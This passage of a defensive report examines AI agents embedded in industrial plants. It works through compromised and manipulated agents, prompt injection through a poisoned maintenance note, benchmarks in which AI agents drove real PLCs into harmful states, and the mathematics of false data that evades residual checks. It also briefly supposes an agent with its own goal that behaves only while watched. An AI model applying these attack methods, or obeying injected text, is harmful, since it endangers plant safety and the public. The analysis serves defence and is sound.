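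### Lessons from past failures

The best-known collection of lessons from such cases is by two American nuclear security scholars, Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. It consists of ten warnings, several of which fit the two cases closely:

- Background checks will not solve the problem. The workers at Doel had all passed theirs.
- Colleagues may not recognise warning signs or report them. At Maroochy, staff spent weeks looking for an installation fault.
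- Insiders may know the security measures and how to get around them, as the valve sign at Doel suggests.
- No single measure is enough, and staff do not always follow security rules.
- Harm does not have to be deliberate to matter.
- Plants should prepare to limit the damage as well as to prevent the act.

The other warnings concern conspiracies among several insiders, the effects of workplace culture and resentment, and managers who believe that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere. The warning about conspiracies may need rethinking for AI, because human conspirators have to find and trust each other, while two copies of one agent could make the same harmful choice without communicating.

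The evidence behind these lessons was deliberately selective. In the transcript of *Insider Threats Panel* (2017), Sagan says that he and Bunn invited specialists whose work they liked, chose the best papers and wrote a summary. They wanted to collect failures because existing guides described only good practice. Some of their main examples come from outside industry, such as the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by her bodyguards.

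A collection of failures can show that a safeguard sometimes fails, but it can't be used to calculate the failure rate. Suppose vetting at a plant turns away five would-be saboteurs and misses a sixth, who later damages a turbine. The collection will include only the sixth, so vetting will look useless even though it stopped five out of six.

Bunn and Sagan also claim that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They infer that insiders were behind the remaining thefts too, because no one noticed the material being taken. This is plausible, but those cases are unsolved. These cases also all involve theft, for which an insider has to get something out of the building, so they are weak evidence of how often insiders commit sabotage. The guide is best used as a list of assumptions for operators to check, and is not a sound basis for estimating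 the risk from an agent.

### Measures before and during trust

In their RUSI commentary, Martin and Mercer describe three groups of personnel security measures: those applied before a person is trusted, those applied while the person is trusted, and the organisational foundations that support both. They expect the same principles to apply to AI, but they do not work through the individual measures. They also concede that many personnel security practices have "little solid basis in evidence", so an operator who copies a measure from people to agents may be copying something that nobody has shown to work on people.

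**Vetting** employees before trusting them corresponds to testing an agent before deploying it. Such tests exist, and a plant can repeat them far more often than Belgium's five-yearly screening. But even a perfect result does not rule out harmful doses. Suppose the agent at the waterworks goes through 3,000 simulated situations without choosing a harmful dose. A standard statistical rule divides three by the number of tests, which gives 95 percent confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations of that kind. If the agent sets the dose every hour, it makes 8,760 decisions a year, so the result is still compatible with almost nine harmful doses a year. The calculation also assumes that the simulated situations resemble the real ones.

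**Probation** has a good counterpart in staged access, where the agent only recommends actions until it has built up a record. The controller on the Japanese distillation column went through a six-month trial of this kind. But a trial covers only the conditions that occur during it, so an agent that joins the waterworks in May and gets write access in November has never dealt with the spring floods.

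**Deterrence** has no clear counterpart for AI agents, because a plant cannot punish an agent as it can an employee. Developers penalise bad outputs in training, but this shapes the agent's behaviour in advance rather than giving it a threat to weigh on the job. An agent pursuing a goal of its own might hold back if it expected staff to catch it and switch it off. That would resemble deterrence, but operators should not rely on it, and it would not stop an agent that an attacker controls or has fooled. Contract penalties can still deter the vendor. Deterrence is not dependable with people either, as Doel 4 shows.

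**Support** means helping employees with stress and grievances early, before they get worse. It might have helped Boden, who had left his employer on bad terms and then failed to get a job with the council. The nearest equivalent for an agent is giving it accurate data, instructions that do not conflict and a way to hand a decision to a person. If managers tell the waterworks agent both to save chlorine and to keep the water disinfected, it needs a safe option when it cannot do both. Engineers can build this now, but the two kinds of support are only loosely similar, because supporting employees works partly by preventing resentment.

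**Removal of access** transfers best from human insiders to agents. A plant can disable an agent's account at once, while Boden still had working equipment months after he resigned. The plant must also cancel any other passwords or keys the agent holds, its scheduled tasks and the vendor's remote connection. Even then, the agent's last command stays in force. If the agent set the dose to 4.0 mg/L just before it lost access, the PLC would keep dosing at 4.0 until someone entered a new value. The plant therefore also has to restore known safe settings.

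The **foundations**, which Martin and Mercer describe as capabilities such as governance and risk management, apply to AI agents with little change. They include an up-to-date inventory and a named manager responsible for the agent's access. Plants already have both for other equipment, so they mostly need to extend them to agents.

### Whether personnel rules apply to agents

Some industries have turned measures like these into binding rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets security standards for the power grid, and its standard CIP-004 covers people with access to important control systems. Version 7, in force since January 2024, has six requirements. Three make sense only for people: security awareness, training and a personnel risk assessment, which includes a check of seven years of criminal history. The other three cover granting and reviewing access,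 revoking it, and controlling access to sensitive information, and an operator could apply them to an agent's account almost unchanged.

But the standard does not require this, because it refers throughout to individuals and personnel. When an employee leaves, for instance, the operator has 24 hours to remove their interactive remote access. NERC's glossary defines this as access by a person and excludes system-to-system communication, which is how an embedded agent would normally connect.

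The American rule for nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.56, comes closer to covering agents. In the form adopted in 2009, it applies to staff who enter protected areas and to any individual whose duties allow them to take electronic actions, on site or remotely, that could harm safety or security. An agent with write access could take such actions. But the plant must establish that the individual is "trustworthy and reliable" through employment history, credit checks, a psychological assessment and observation of behaviour, and only the last of these makes sense for software. The natural reading is that the rule covers only people, potentially including a vendor's engineer who can change the agent remotely.

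Agents are still subject to some regulation, since both industries have separate cybersecurity rules for computer systems. On the grid, NERC's CIP-010 requires operators to track software changes on covered systems and, for the most critical ones, to test that a change has not weakened security controls. A new version of an agent could pass a test like this, which checks passwords, network ports and permissions, and still choose worse chlorine doses than the old one. Personnel rules require someone to judge whether a new employee is reliable, but neither they nor the cybersecurity rules clearly require anyone to make that judgement about an agent.

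## Compromised agents

Testing an agent before deployment helps only if the same agent later runs in the plant. An attacker who compromises the agent can change how it behaves, so the operator can no longer rely on the test results.

Engineers can check for compromise by comparing the agent with a clean copy. Suppose the chlorine setpoint at the example waterworks jumps from 2.0 to 4.0 mg/L at 3 am, under the agent's name. The engineers restore a clean copy of the approved agent and its tools, and give it the same readings, laboratory results and shift notes. They run this test many times, because a language model may not give the same answer twice. If the clean copy also tends to choose 4.0, the cause is probably the agent's own judgement or something it read. If the copy stays near 2.0, someone has probably tampered with the agent or used its account.

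The check fails if an attacker altered the model at the vendor before delivery, because the approved copy contains the same alteration. The agent is still compromised, even though the operator installed exactly what the vendor delivered. An ordinary vendor update does not count as compromise, however much it changes the agent's behaviour, because no attacker is involved.

### Four routes into an agent

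An embedded agent consists of a model, a program that runs the model, the tools it calls and the account it uses. An attacker gains something different by compromising each one.

| What the attacker takes over | What the attacker gains at the waterworks | What the attacker does not gain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credentials | The account's permissions: reading plant records and setting the dose | Control of the agent, which keeps running |
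| The program around the model | The same permissions, and the agent's own log | The PLC's program and the safety system |
| The model | The agent's decisions | Control of any checks in the surrounding program |
| A third-party tool, such as a demand forecast | Control of what that tool tells the agent, and any access the tool has | Control of the agent's other sources |

When someone uses **stolen credentials**, the real agent keeps running. If the thief raises the chlorine dose from 2.0 to 4.0, the agent may notice the chlorine level rising and set the dose back. The plant's records would then show one account repeatedly reversing its own changes, which is a warning sign. Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a thief can use them.

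Altered software is harder to investigate, because the program that sends the agent's commands often also writes its log. An altered program could record a setpoint of 2.0 while sending 4.0. The supervisory server's records would show 4.0, so staff should not rely on the agent's log alone.

A replaced model uses the agent's genuine account and program, and its actions are recorded in the genuine log. It could choose sensible doses for months and then behave differently under a condition the attacker chose. Engineers can detect a swap made at the plant by comparing the model file's digital fingerprint with the one the vendor published, but this won't reveal a swap made before the vendor calculated the fingerprint. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the operator has no file to check.

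**A corrupted third-party tool**, such as a forecasting tool, can mislead an agent whose model and program are intact. This resembles prompt injection and other manipulation, except that the attacker has altered a component the operator installed rather than material the agent reads. Replacing the tool with a clean version solves the problem, whereas a clean copy of a manipulated agent may be misled by the same text again.

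### From a reachable controller to physical harm

An attacker who can reach a controller still has to turn that access into physical harm. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents can do this. It connected four real commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulations of a single tank, a heater, a mixing process and a set of four linked tanks.

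Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited feedback. It received no information about which protocol the controller used, where the controller stored its values or how the control program worked. It had an hour and 100 actions. To succeed, it had to hold the process in a defined harmful condition, such as a temperature above 130°C, for 30 seconds. The researchers scored the runs from independent records rather than the agents' own claims of success.

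Five models, four controllers, four processes and three repetitions made 240 runs.

| Furthest point reached | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid reading from the controller | 98 | 40.8% |
| Valid reading, but no change to a relevant value | 5 | 2.1% |
| Relevant value changed, but harmful condition not sustained | 62 | 25.8% |
| Harmful condition sustained | 75 | 31.3% |

Most of the early failures occurred on two controllers. Only 12 of 60 runs obtained a valid reading from the Beckhoff controller and 12 of 60 from the Mitsubishi, compared with 118 of 120 from the other two. Zhou and colleagues believe an unfamiliar interface slows an attacker, but they warn operators not to treat it as a lasting security barrier.

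In the 62 runs in the third row, the agents changed a value that mattered but failed because the control program kept counteracting the change or because they could not hold several conditions at once. Forty of these runs still kept the process in an abnormal state for at least five seconds.

Success rates differed widely between models. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 succeeded in 37 of 192 combined. GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 runs and succeeded in 38 of them. An attacker can choose the best model available, so the overall success rate of 31.3 percent probably understates the threat in this setting. Refusals also counted as failures, so the rates partly reflect willingness to take part as well as skill.

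### Why more process data helped

In a second comparison, the researchers gave the agents a fuller view of the process, adding intermediate physical measurements, the state of the control loops and short summaries of recent behaviour. They ran 90 matched pairs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, leaving out the single tank. With the basic view, 86 runs changed a relevant value, and 38 of those (44.2 percent) sustained the harmful condition. With the fuller view, 89 runs changed a relevant value, and 57 of those (64.0 percent) sustained it.

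Every run found and read the controller, with or without the extra data. The data helped in later steps, probably by giving the agent feedback on its changes. A controller's confirmation that it has stored a new value does not show whether the process will respond. At the waterworks, for example, the PLC recalculates the pump speed in every cycle to reach the setpoint, so a change to the setpoint would last but a change to the speed would not. An agent that sees only the final chlorine reading may struggle to tell why a change had no effect, while one that also sees the pump command can see the PLC overwrite the change.

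This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not isolate it. The researchers added all the extra data at once, so the association they report between the fuller view and success does not show which part of the data helped.

One recommendation is to avoid automatically giving write permission to everyone who sees detailed process data. This is sensible for a dashboard or a maintenance contractor but hard to apply to an embedded agent, whose job is to read the data and then change the process.

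### What this implies for an embedded agent

The benchmark agents were intruders without plant knowledge. The waterworks agent starts with a working connection, the plant's procedures, detailed process data and permission to change a setpoint that the PLC will follow. An attacker who takes it over would avoid the obstacle that stopped 98 runs and much of what stopped another 62.

A further test supports the first part of this inference. An easier connection let more agents reach the process but did not make them better at controlling it. When the researchers replaced the four commercial controllers with a software PLC that used a single common protocol, all 60 runs changed a relevant value, but only 30 (50.0 percent) sustained the harmful condition. This is slightly below the commercial controllers' rate, where 54.7 percent of runs that made a relevant change succeeded.

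The 64 percent figure still cannot be taken as the probability that a compromised embedded agent will cause harm. The laboratory controllers were deliberately writable, and agents could change many values, while the waterworks agent can change only one. Some of the harmful conditions required several coordinated changes, which one setpoint might not allow. The researchers had also confirmed beforehand that every goal was achievable, and no operator was present to intervene. These differences suggest a lower probability at a real plant, although the agent's permission to change the setpoint and the stronger models released since then suggest a higher one.

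The benchmark also doesn't measure how often attackers compromise embedded agents, and the overall risk depends heavily on that rate. If the waterworks agent has a 1 in 10 chance of being compromised each year, and 64 percent of compromises lead to harm, the plant should expect harm about once in 16 years. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the interval is about 1,560 years. Using 44.2 percent instead of 64 has a much smaller effect, lengthening the 16-year interval to only 23 years. Nobody has published a reliable rate of compromise, so any precise risk figure an operator gives is mostly a guess.

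### Tests that start further away

In October 2026, Booz Allen, an American government contractor, ran tests that started further from the equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the AI models in its isolated laboratory met every objective in eight scenarios and went from a compromised network perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) reports that the 16 minutes also included manipulating physical equipment. Townsend's narrower account is safer to rely on.

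The tests show that AI models can cross an unfamiliar industrial network quickly under laboratory conditions, but they do not measure how often attackers breach the perimeter, because the 16 minutes are counted from after the breach. The perfect score over eight scenarios is also limited evidence of reliability. Even eight successes in eight independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 69 percent. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest here. Its Vellox Labs Guile product steers AI attackers away from real systems and towards decoys, according to ExecutiveBiz.

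If a real plant's network were as easy to cross as the laboratory's, taking over an embedded agent would save an attacker only about 15 minutes, and the agent would be useful mainly because its commands look legitimate. In a plant with well-separated networks, the agent is more useful as a way in, because its connections may cross boundaries that would otherwise stop an attacker.

The security company Frenos tested only whether models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Three of ten unnamed models produced complete plans in roughly 90 percent of attempts, while the strongest American open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did so in 5.2 percent (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). Success at planning is weaker evidence than success against a working controller, because an attack can still fail after the planning stage, as in the 62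 benchmark runs that changed a relevant value but did not succeed.

### AI-written scripts aimed at real controllers

NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued with CISA and three other American agencies, warns that attackers are using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. The scripts are disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and control program. The attackers look for internet-exposed controllers that run outdated software or are weakly protected. Water and energy are among the most targeted sectors.

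The agencies believe the attackers are probably studying their targets and refining their tools to prepare for later disruption. The advisory describes no physical damage. It concerns people using AI to write attack software, so it provides no evidence that anyone has compromised an embedded agent.

The warning's main lesson may have little to do with AI. In *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, says operators should stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. The agencies' advice includes taking controllers off the internet, installing security updates and tightening access, all of which would also make sense if people had written every script by hand.

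A malicious script could pass for a plant's own agent unless staff know exactly what the agent's normal traffic looks like. NSA advises operators to look for activity outside working hours, changes without a work order, and patterns that suggest automated scripts rather than people. The waterworks agent produces all three every night as part of its normal job.

### Compared with a compromised engineer's account

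Whether a compromised agent is worse than a compromised engineer's account depends first on permissions. At the waterworks, an attacker would probably prefer the account of the engineer who programs the PLC. That account can change far more than the agent's one setpoint, including any limit on the dose, and may also give access to email and remote connections to other equipment.

The agent is also easier to do without than an engineer. Staff can disable the agent and set the dose themselves the same night, but locking out the only engineer who can repair the PLC's program may delay the recovery.

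A compromised agent is usually worse than a compromised engineer's account with similar permissions, partly because its misuse is harder to notice. If an engineer works 40 hours a week, any use of the account in the other 128 hours is suspicious, but an agent runs all 168. If the agent sets the dose every hour, a harmful dose change is one of 168 entries that week. A change to the control logic would be easier to notice, because it might be the only one that month. An engineer can also spot an unfamiliar login, and a colleague can phone the engineer to ask about a strange command. A compromised agent's answer to the same question would be unreliable, because the attacker may control it.

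An altered model or tool could expose every plant that installs it, while an engineer's stolen account normally exposes only the plants where that engineer works.

Someone who stole an account once had to understand industrial control to do much with it, but that protection is weakening. The agencies write that AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to develop working attack scripts, and the benchmark agents worked out unfamiliar controllers as they went.

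The most dangerous arrangement combines both problems. Suppose the waterworks' staff let the agent log in with the engineer's account to save time during installation. An attacker who compromised the agent could then rewrite the PLC's program, and the records would list the change under the engineer's name, alongside the automated work the agent does under that name at all hours.

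## Manipulated agents

A manipulated agent is the same agent the operator installed, but something it reads leads it to do harm. *AgentVisor* (2026), a proposal for protecting agents, assumes an attacker who can alter the agent's inputs but cannot modify the agent, its standing instructions or its tools. Restoring a clean copy, which can repair a compromised agent, is therefore unlikely to help.

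Suppose a maintenance note at the example waterworks contains an instruction to set the chlorine to 4.0 mg/L, and the agent obeys it. This is prompt injection. Suppose instead that an attacker has altered the chlorine readings to show 1.0 mg/L when the water contains 2.0. The agent raises the dose, as a good operator would given that reading. This is false data injection, which is harder to spot in the agent's records because the agent's reasoning is sound.

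Hidden instructions and false data need different defences, so engineers have to know which one they face. To find a hidden instruction, they can rerun the agent's decision, leaving out a different text each time. If the dose returns to about 2.0 whenever one particular note is missing, that note is the likely cause. The test cannot expose a false reading, because leaving out a true reading of 1.0 would change the dose just as much. A false statement in a note, such as a report that a running filter is out of service, also counts as false data, and the test would show only that the note affected the dose, not that it was untrue.

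### Why a language model can mistake text for an instruction

A PLC stores its program separately from its data. A chlorine reading, for example, arrives as a number in a fixed location, and no value of that number can change the program. A language model has no such separation. The software around it joins the operator's standing instructions, the current request and any retrieved documents into one sequence of text, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence.

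Developers mark where each part of a model's input came from and train models to give the operator's part more weight. These measures make a model less likely to obey a stray instruction, but it still can. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls the lack of a reliable division between these parts a basic weakness of current models, and *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "instruction boundary collapse".

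Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would not work, because plant documents are full of instructions that the agent should follow, such as the dosing procedure's instruction to add 0.2 mg/L when a filter is out of service. Whether the agent should obey an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the operator allows that person to decide, and the agent may not be able to tell either from the wording alone.

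An injected instruction can affect dosing without naming a dose. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), it can influence which tool an agent selects, what values the agent supplies, or how the agent interprets earlier results. At the waterworks, the agent might change the setpoint when it should only have written a report, enter 4.0 instead of 2.2, or dismiss a high laboratory result as a faulty test.

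### Who can write what the agent reads

An operator can list the texts that an agent reads and the people who can write to each. For the example waterworks, the list might look like this:

| Text | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Shift notes | Operators |
| Maintenance tickets | Technicians and contractors, plus anyone with the address if the plant turns emails into tickets |
| Manuals and procedures | Plant engineers, equipment vendors, anyone who can edit the document store |
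| Alarm messages | Engineers who configure the wording, including the vendor's |
| Comments on laboratory results | Laboratory staff, in-house or external |
| Delivery notes | Suppliers, and anyone who can imitate them |

If the agent becomes a confused deputy, anyone in the right-hand column may be able to change the dose through it.

Restricting who can edit these records does not prevent every attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes three ways an attacker can get instructions to the model: hiding them in material that the model later retrieves, sending them to an automated system that passes them to the model, and tricking a user into supplying them. An operator who copies a troubleshooting tip from a website into a request to the agent could supply such instructions, and permissions on the ticket system would not prevent it.

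Access controls on the data may not help much either. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) tested a group of cooperating agents that answered staff questions from a company database. The attacker could not see the private table but could place text in the public one. When an employee with full access asked an ordinary question, the planted text misled one agent, which misled the next, until the group emailed private data to the attacker. The agents used only that employee's permissions. Four of the five models tested, all from 2025, were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack.

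### How often injections succeed

Agents were easy to mislead in early tests. Syed and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which prompt injections succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. Newer models resist injections far better, but the success rate measured in tests depends heavily on the attacker.

The most widely used test grew out of a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition's first edition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. An agent's own summary of its shift at a plant is therefore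 poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

The harmful actions also resembled the agent's ordinary work, as a change of dose would at the waterworks. But participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. A contractor writing a maintenance note would usually have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks in which the attacker writes a single message and cannot adapt it to the agent's replies.

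Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and developers now test new models on the attacks that worked best. Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, together with tests against attackers that adapt:

| Test | Attacker | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1,804 attacks from past competitions | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
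| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated, trained on these scenarios | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding, same scenarios | Stronger version of the same attacker | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer by screen and mouse, 14 scenarios | Automated, trained on these scenarios | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |

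The safeguards include software that checks incoming material for suspected injections before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, a second program also blocked dangerous actions.

The 1.0 percent and 56.87 percent figures describe the same product, but the first comes from a benchmark with fixed attacks. The 56.87 percent comes from a strong coding attacker that had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, conditions that Anthropic regards as far more permissive than real ones.

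When a filter detects sensitive cybersecurity content, the product passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks by the strong coding attacker came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This is encouraging about the newer model, although the filter may have left the milder attacks to it. Because of this routing, the model that a plant's engineers tested may not be the one that reads a particular note.

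Other models did worse on the fixed benchmark. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2 percent of the time against the best rival it compared, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0 percent for its predecessor, on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks. A plant that keeps its agent on its own server, cut off from the internet, may not be able to use the most resistant models.

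Both companies have since released newer versions, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Results can also differ sharply between settings. In February, VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a constrained coding environment, but that in a graphical interface the attacker had a 78.6 percent chance of success by the 200th attempt. Seven months later, Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable in coding than in a graphical interface. The tests used different attackers, so they do not show that the newer model was weaker in coding and stronger in the graphical interface than the older one. They suggest that a success rate from one setting is a poor guide to another. None of these tests involved an agent that controls an industrial process.

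If each malicious note had even a 0.1 percent chance of working and the attempts were independent, a contractor who planted one note a day for a year would have about a 31 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a model that resists an attack once tends to resist it again. Staff would also have a year in which to notice the strange notes.

### When the readings are false

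False data has a longer history in industry than prompt injection. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It took over the plant's PLCs, recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them while it drove the equipment outside its safe range, so the plant appeared to operators to be running normally. The same data would have misled an AI agent just as much, even if the agent itself had not been compromised.

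A recording does not respond to the agent's actions. If the waterworks agent raises the setpoint from 2.0 to 2.1 mg/L and the reading does not change, something is wrong. An attacker can avoid this by altering live readings instead of replaying old ones. The PLC at the waterworks receives the analyser's signal directly, while the agent sees a copy in the historian. Suppose an attacker subtracts 1.0 mg/L from every value on its way to the historian. The water contains 2.0 mg/L, but the agent sees 1.0 and raises the setpoint to 3.0. The PLC then brings the chlorine to 3.0, the historian shows 2.0, and the agent appears to have solved the problem.

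Engineers often look for bad readings by checking whether measurements agree with each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker who knows how the measurements relate can defeat this check. A grid's control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the state of the grid, x, from its meter readings, z. In the simplified linear model that Liu and colleagues used, the two are related by

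z = Hx + e

where H is a table of numbers fixed by the layout and electrical properties of the grid, and e is the meters' ordinary error. There are more meters than unknowns, so the control centre calculates the best-fitting state, x̂, by weighted least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

Here W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The centre then compares the actual readings with Hx̂, the readings the estimate implies. If the size of the difference z − Hx̂ exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad.

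Now let the attacker choose any false change in the state, c, and add a = Hc to the readings. Putting z + Hc into the formula gives an estimate of x̂ + c, so the centre's picture of the grid is wrong by exactly the amount the attacker chose. But the difference that the centre checks is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before the attack. If the true readings passed the check, so will the false ones.

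For example, suppose the waterworks has three chlorine analysers at one point. They all measure the same quantity, so H is a column of three ones and, with equal weights, the best estimate is the average. The plant raises an alarm when the size of the difference between the readings and this estimate, called the residual, exceeds 0.3.

| Analysers lowered by 1.0 mg/L | Readings | Estimate | Residual | Alarm |
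|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 0.14 | No |
| One | 1.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 1.67 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Two | 1.0, 1.1, 1.9 | 1.33 | 0.70 | Yes |
| All three | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.14 | No |

The check tests only whether the readings agree, so an attacker who controls all of them can pass it with a false value. Thirty analysers would be no better than three if all their readings passed through the server that the attacker controls. Likewise, comparing 200 trends from the historian doesn't protect an agent against an attacker who can rewrite the historian and understands how the trends should fit together.

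An attacker may need to alter only a few readings. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that altering readings from 10 of them was usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one chosen quantity. They acknowledge that the attack is demanding, since the attacker has to know the grid's configuration and alter the readings before the control centre uses them. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) lists later studies that extended the attack to more realistic nonlinear models and to attackers with incomplete knowledge.

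### Deceiving an agent and deceiving an operator

People also act on forged messages and false displays. A convincing note from a supposed contractor might lead an operator to raise the dose as easily as it would an agent. Security specialists call deceiving staff in this way social engineering. The valve sign at Doel 4 that wrongly showed "closed" gave false data to human readers.

But a person on site can check things that never pass through the plant's computers. The operator at the waterworks can phone the contractor, walk to the dosing room, hear that the pump is running faster than usual, or smell chlorine. A hand sample and a colour test measure the chlorine in a few minutes. Centrifuges change pitch when they change speed, so someone standing beside the machines at Natanz might have heard the speed changes that the screens did not show. The embedded agent has none of these checks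 unless the plant provides them.

People who are near the equipment and have time to look can check the data against what they see. An operator who supervises six waterworks from a remote control room sees much the same data as the agent. Replacing the last person on site may therefore remove a check on false data, even if that person never touched the controls.

An attacker can also rehearse on an agent, but has no copy of a human operator to practise on. The automated attackers in Anthropic's coding tests trained against earlier Claude models and then worked unchanged on newer ones. A human operator is also likely to become suspicious after a third strange request from the same contractor, while an agent that keeps no record of earlier notes may judge each one afresh. However, an agent can compare every note with that day's work orders and readings, which few operators have time to do.

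### Keeping text away from actions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that language models will remain vulnerable and try to make the system around them safe. Once an agent has read untrusted text, they argue, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard, so each of their six designs gives up some flexibility:

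- An action selector translates a request into one of a few prepared actions and never sees the results. A maintenance note cannot influence it, because it does not read maintenance notes.
- A plan-then-execute agent fixes its steps before it reads anything untrusted. A note cannot add a step, but if "enter the new dose" is already in the plan, the note can still change the number.
- In a map-reduce design, a separate model with no tools reads each text and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A second stage combines the answers and acts.
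- In a dual-model design, one model uses the tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads the text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them without showing their contents to the model that acts.
- A code-then-execute agent writes a program for the task before any untrusted data reaches it. The data can affect values in the program but not its steps.
- Context minimisation deletes a user's request once it has served its purpose, so that an instruction hidden in it cannot affect later output.

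A fixed plan is weak protection for an agent that sets doses, because the dose is what an attacker wants to change. Map-reduce is more useful. Suppose a poisoned note reports that filter 2 is out of service and adds an instruction to set the chlorine to 4.0 mg/L. A model with no tools reads the note and answers only whether it reports a filter out of service. Because the answer is yes, a rule from the plant's procedure raises the dose from 2.0 to 2.2 mg/L. The instruction to set 4.0 mg/L never reaches anything that can act on it. If the filter report is also false, the water gets 0.2 mg/L too much chlorine, which is the largest error the note can cause.

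However, the agent can then respond only to what engineers thought to ask about. A shift note about a smell of chlorine near the storage tank would produce the answer "no" if no question covered it, and the agent would carry on. Engineers can add more questions, which makes the agent more like a conventional optimiser, or send unusual notes to a person, which gives staff back some of the work the agent was meant to save.

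None of this protects against a false chlorine reading, because a false reading of 1.0 is still a valid number where the design expects one.

### Fixed checks between the agent and the pump

Another defence leaves the agent free to read and reason but puts ordinary software between its decision and the equipment. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for gateways, the devices that link networked sensors and appliances to a wider network. Language models propose combinations of security measures, and a program with fixed rules makes the final choice. The program accepts only measures that are on a list of ten, do not conflict with one another, and are within the gateway's capacity to run. In tests with up to 1,000 decisions, it never activated a conflicting combination.

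The design accounts for attackers who distort the data that the models read. Such an attacker cannot make the gateway take an action that is not on the list, but may still steer it towards a poor choice from the list. The guarantee also requires that the attacker cannot alter the rules or the list.

At the waterworks, the check could be as simple as a permitted range for the setpoint, say 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L. It would block the 4.0 from the poisoned note. With the false reading, it would stop the agent at 2.5 instead of 3.0, which halves the overdose but doesn't reveal that anything is wrong. It would also block a justified 3.0 during a contamination scare, so someone has to be available to override it. The check should not depend on the agent's explanation. If a second language model approved doses after reading the agent's reasons, text from the poisoned note could reach that model too.

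### Measurements of a different origin

Only a measurement that the attacker does not control can expose the false reading. A hand sample would show 3.0 mg/L while the historian shows 2.0. The weight of the chlorine container is another check, because at 3.0 mg/L the pump uses 1.5 kilograms an hour instead of 1. After four hours, the container is 2 kilograms lighter than the historian's figures imply. Measurements can also test the poisoned note. If the note lists filter 2 as out of service but a flow meter shows 250 cubic metres an hour passing through it, the agent should not act on the note.

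To be independent, these measurements need a separate data route as well as a separate instrument. If the container's scale sends its readings through the same server as the analyser, an attacker on that server can adjust both. Once a technician types a hand sample's result into a database, an attacker who can edit that database can change it too. The technician should therefore compare the result with the analyser's own display before entering it anywhere. Independent measurements also catch ordinary faults, such as the stuck gauge that preceded the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005.

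Independent checks are slow, expensive, or both. If staff take a hand sample every four hours, as much as 2,000 cubic metres of overdosed water can leave the plant before anyone finds out. Extra instruments need calibration, and their readings will sometimes differ from the analyser's for reasons other than tampering.

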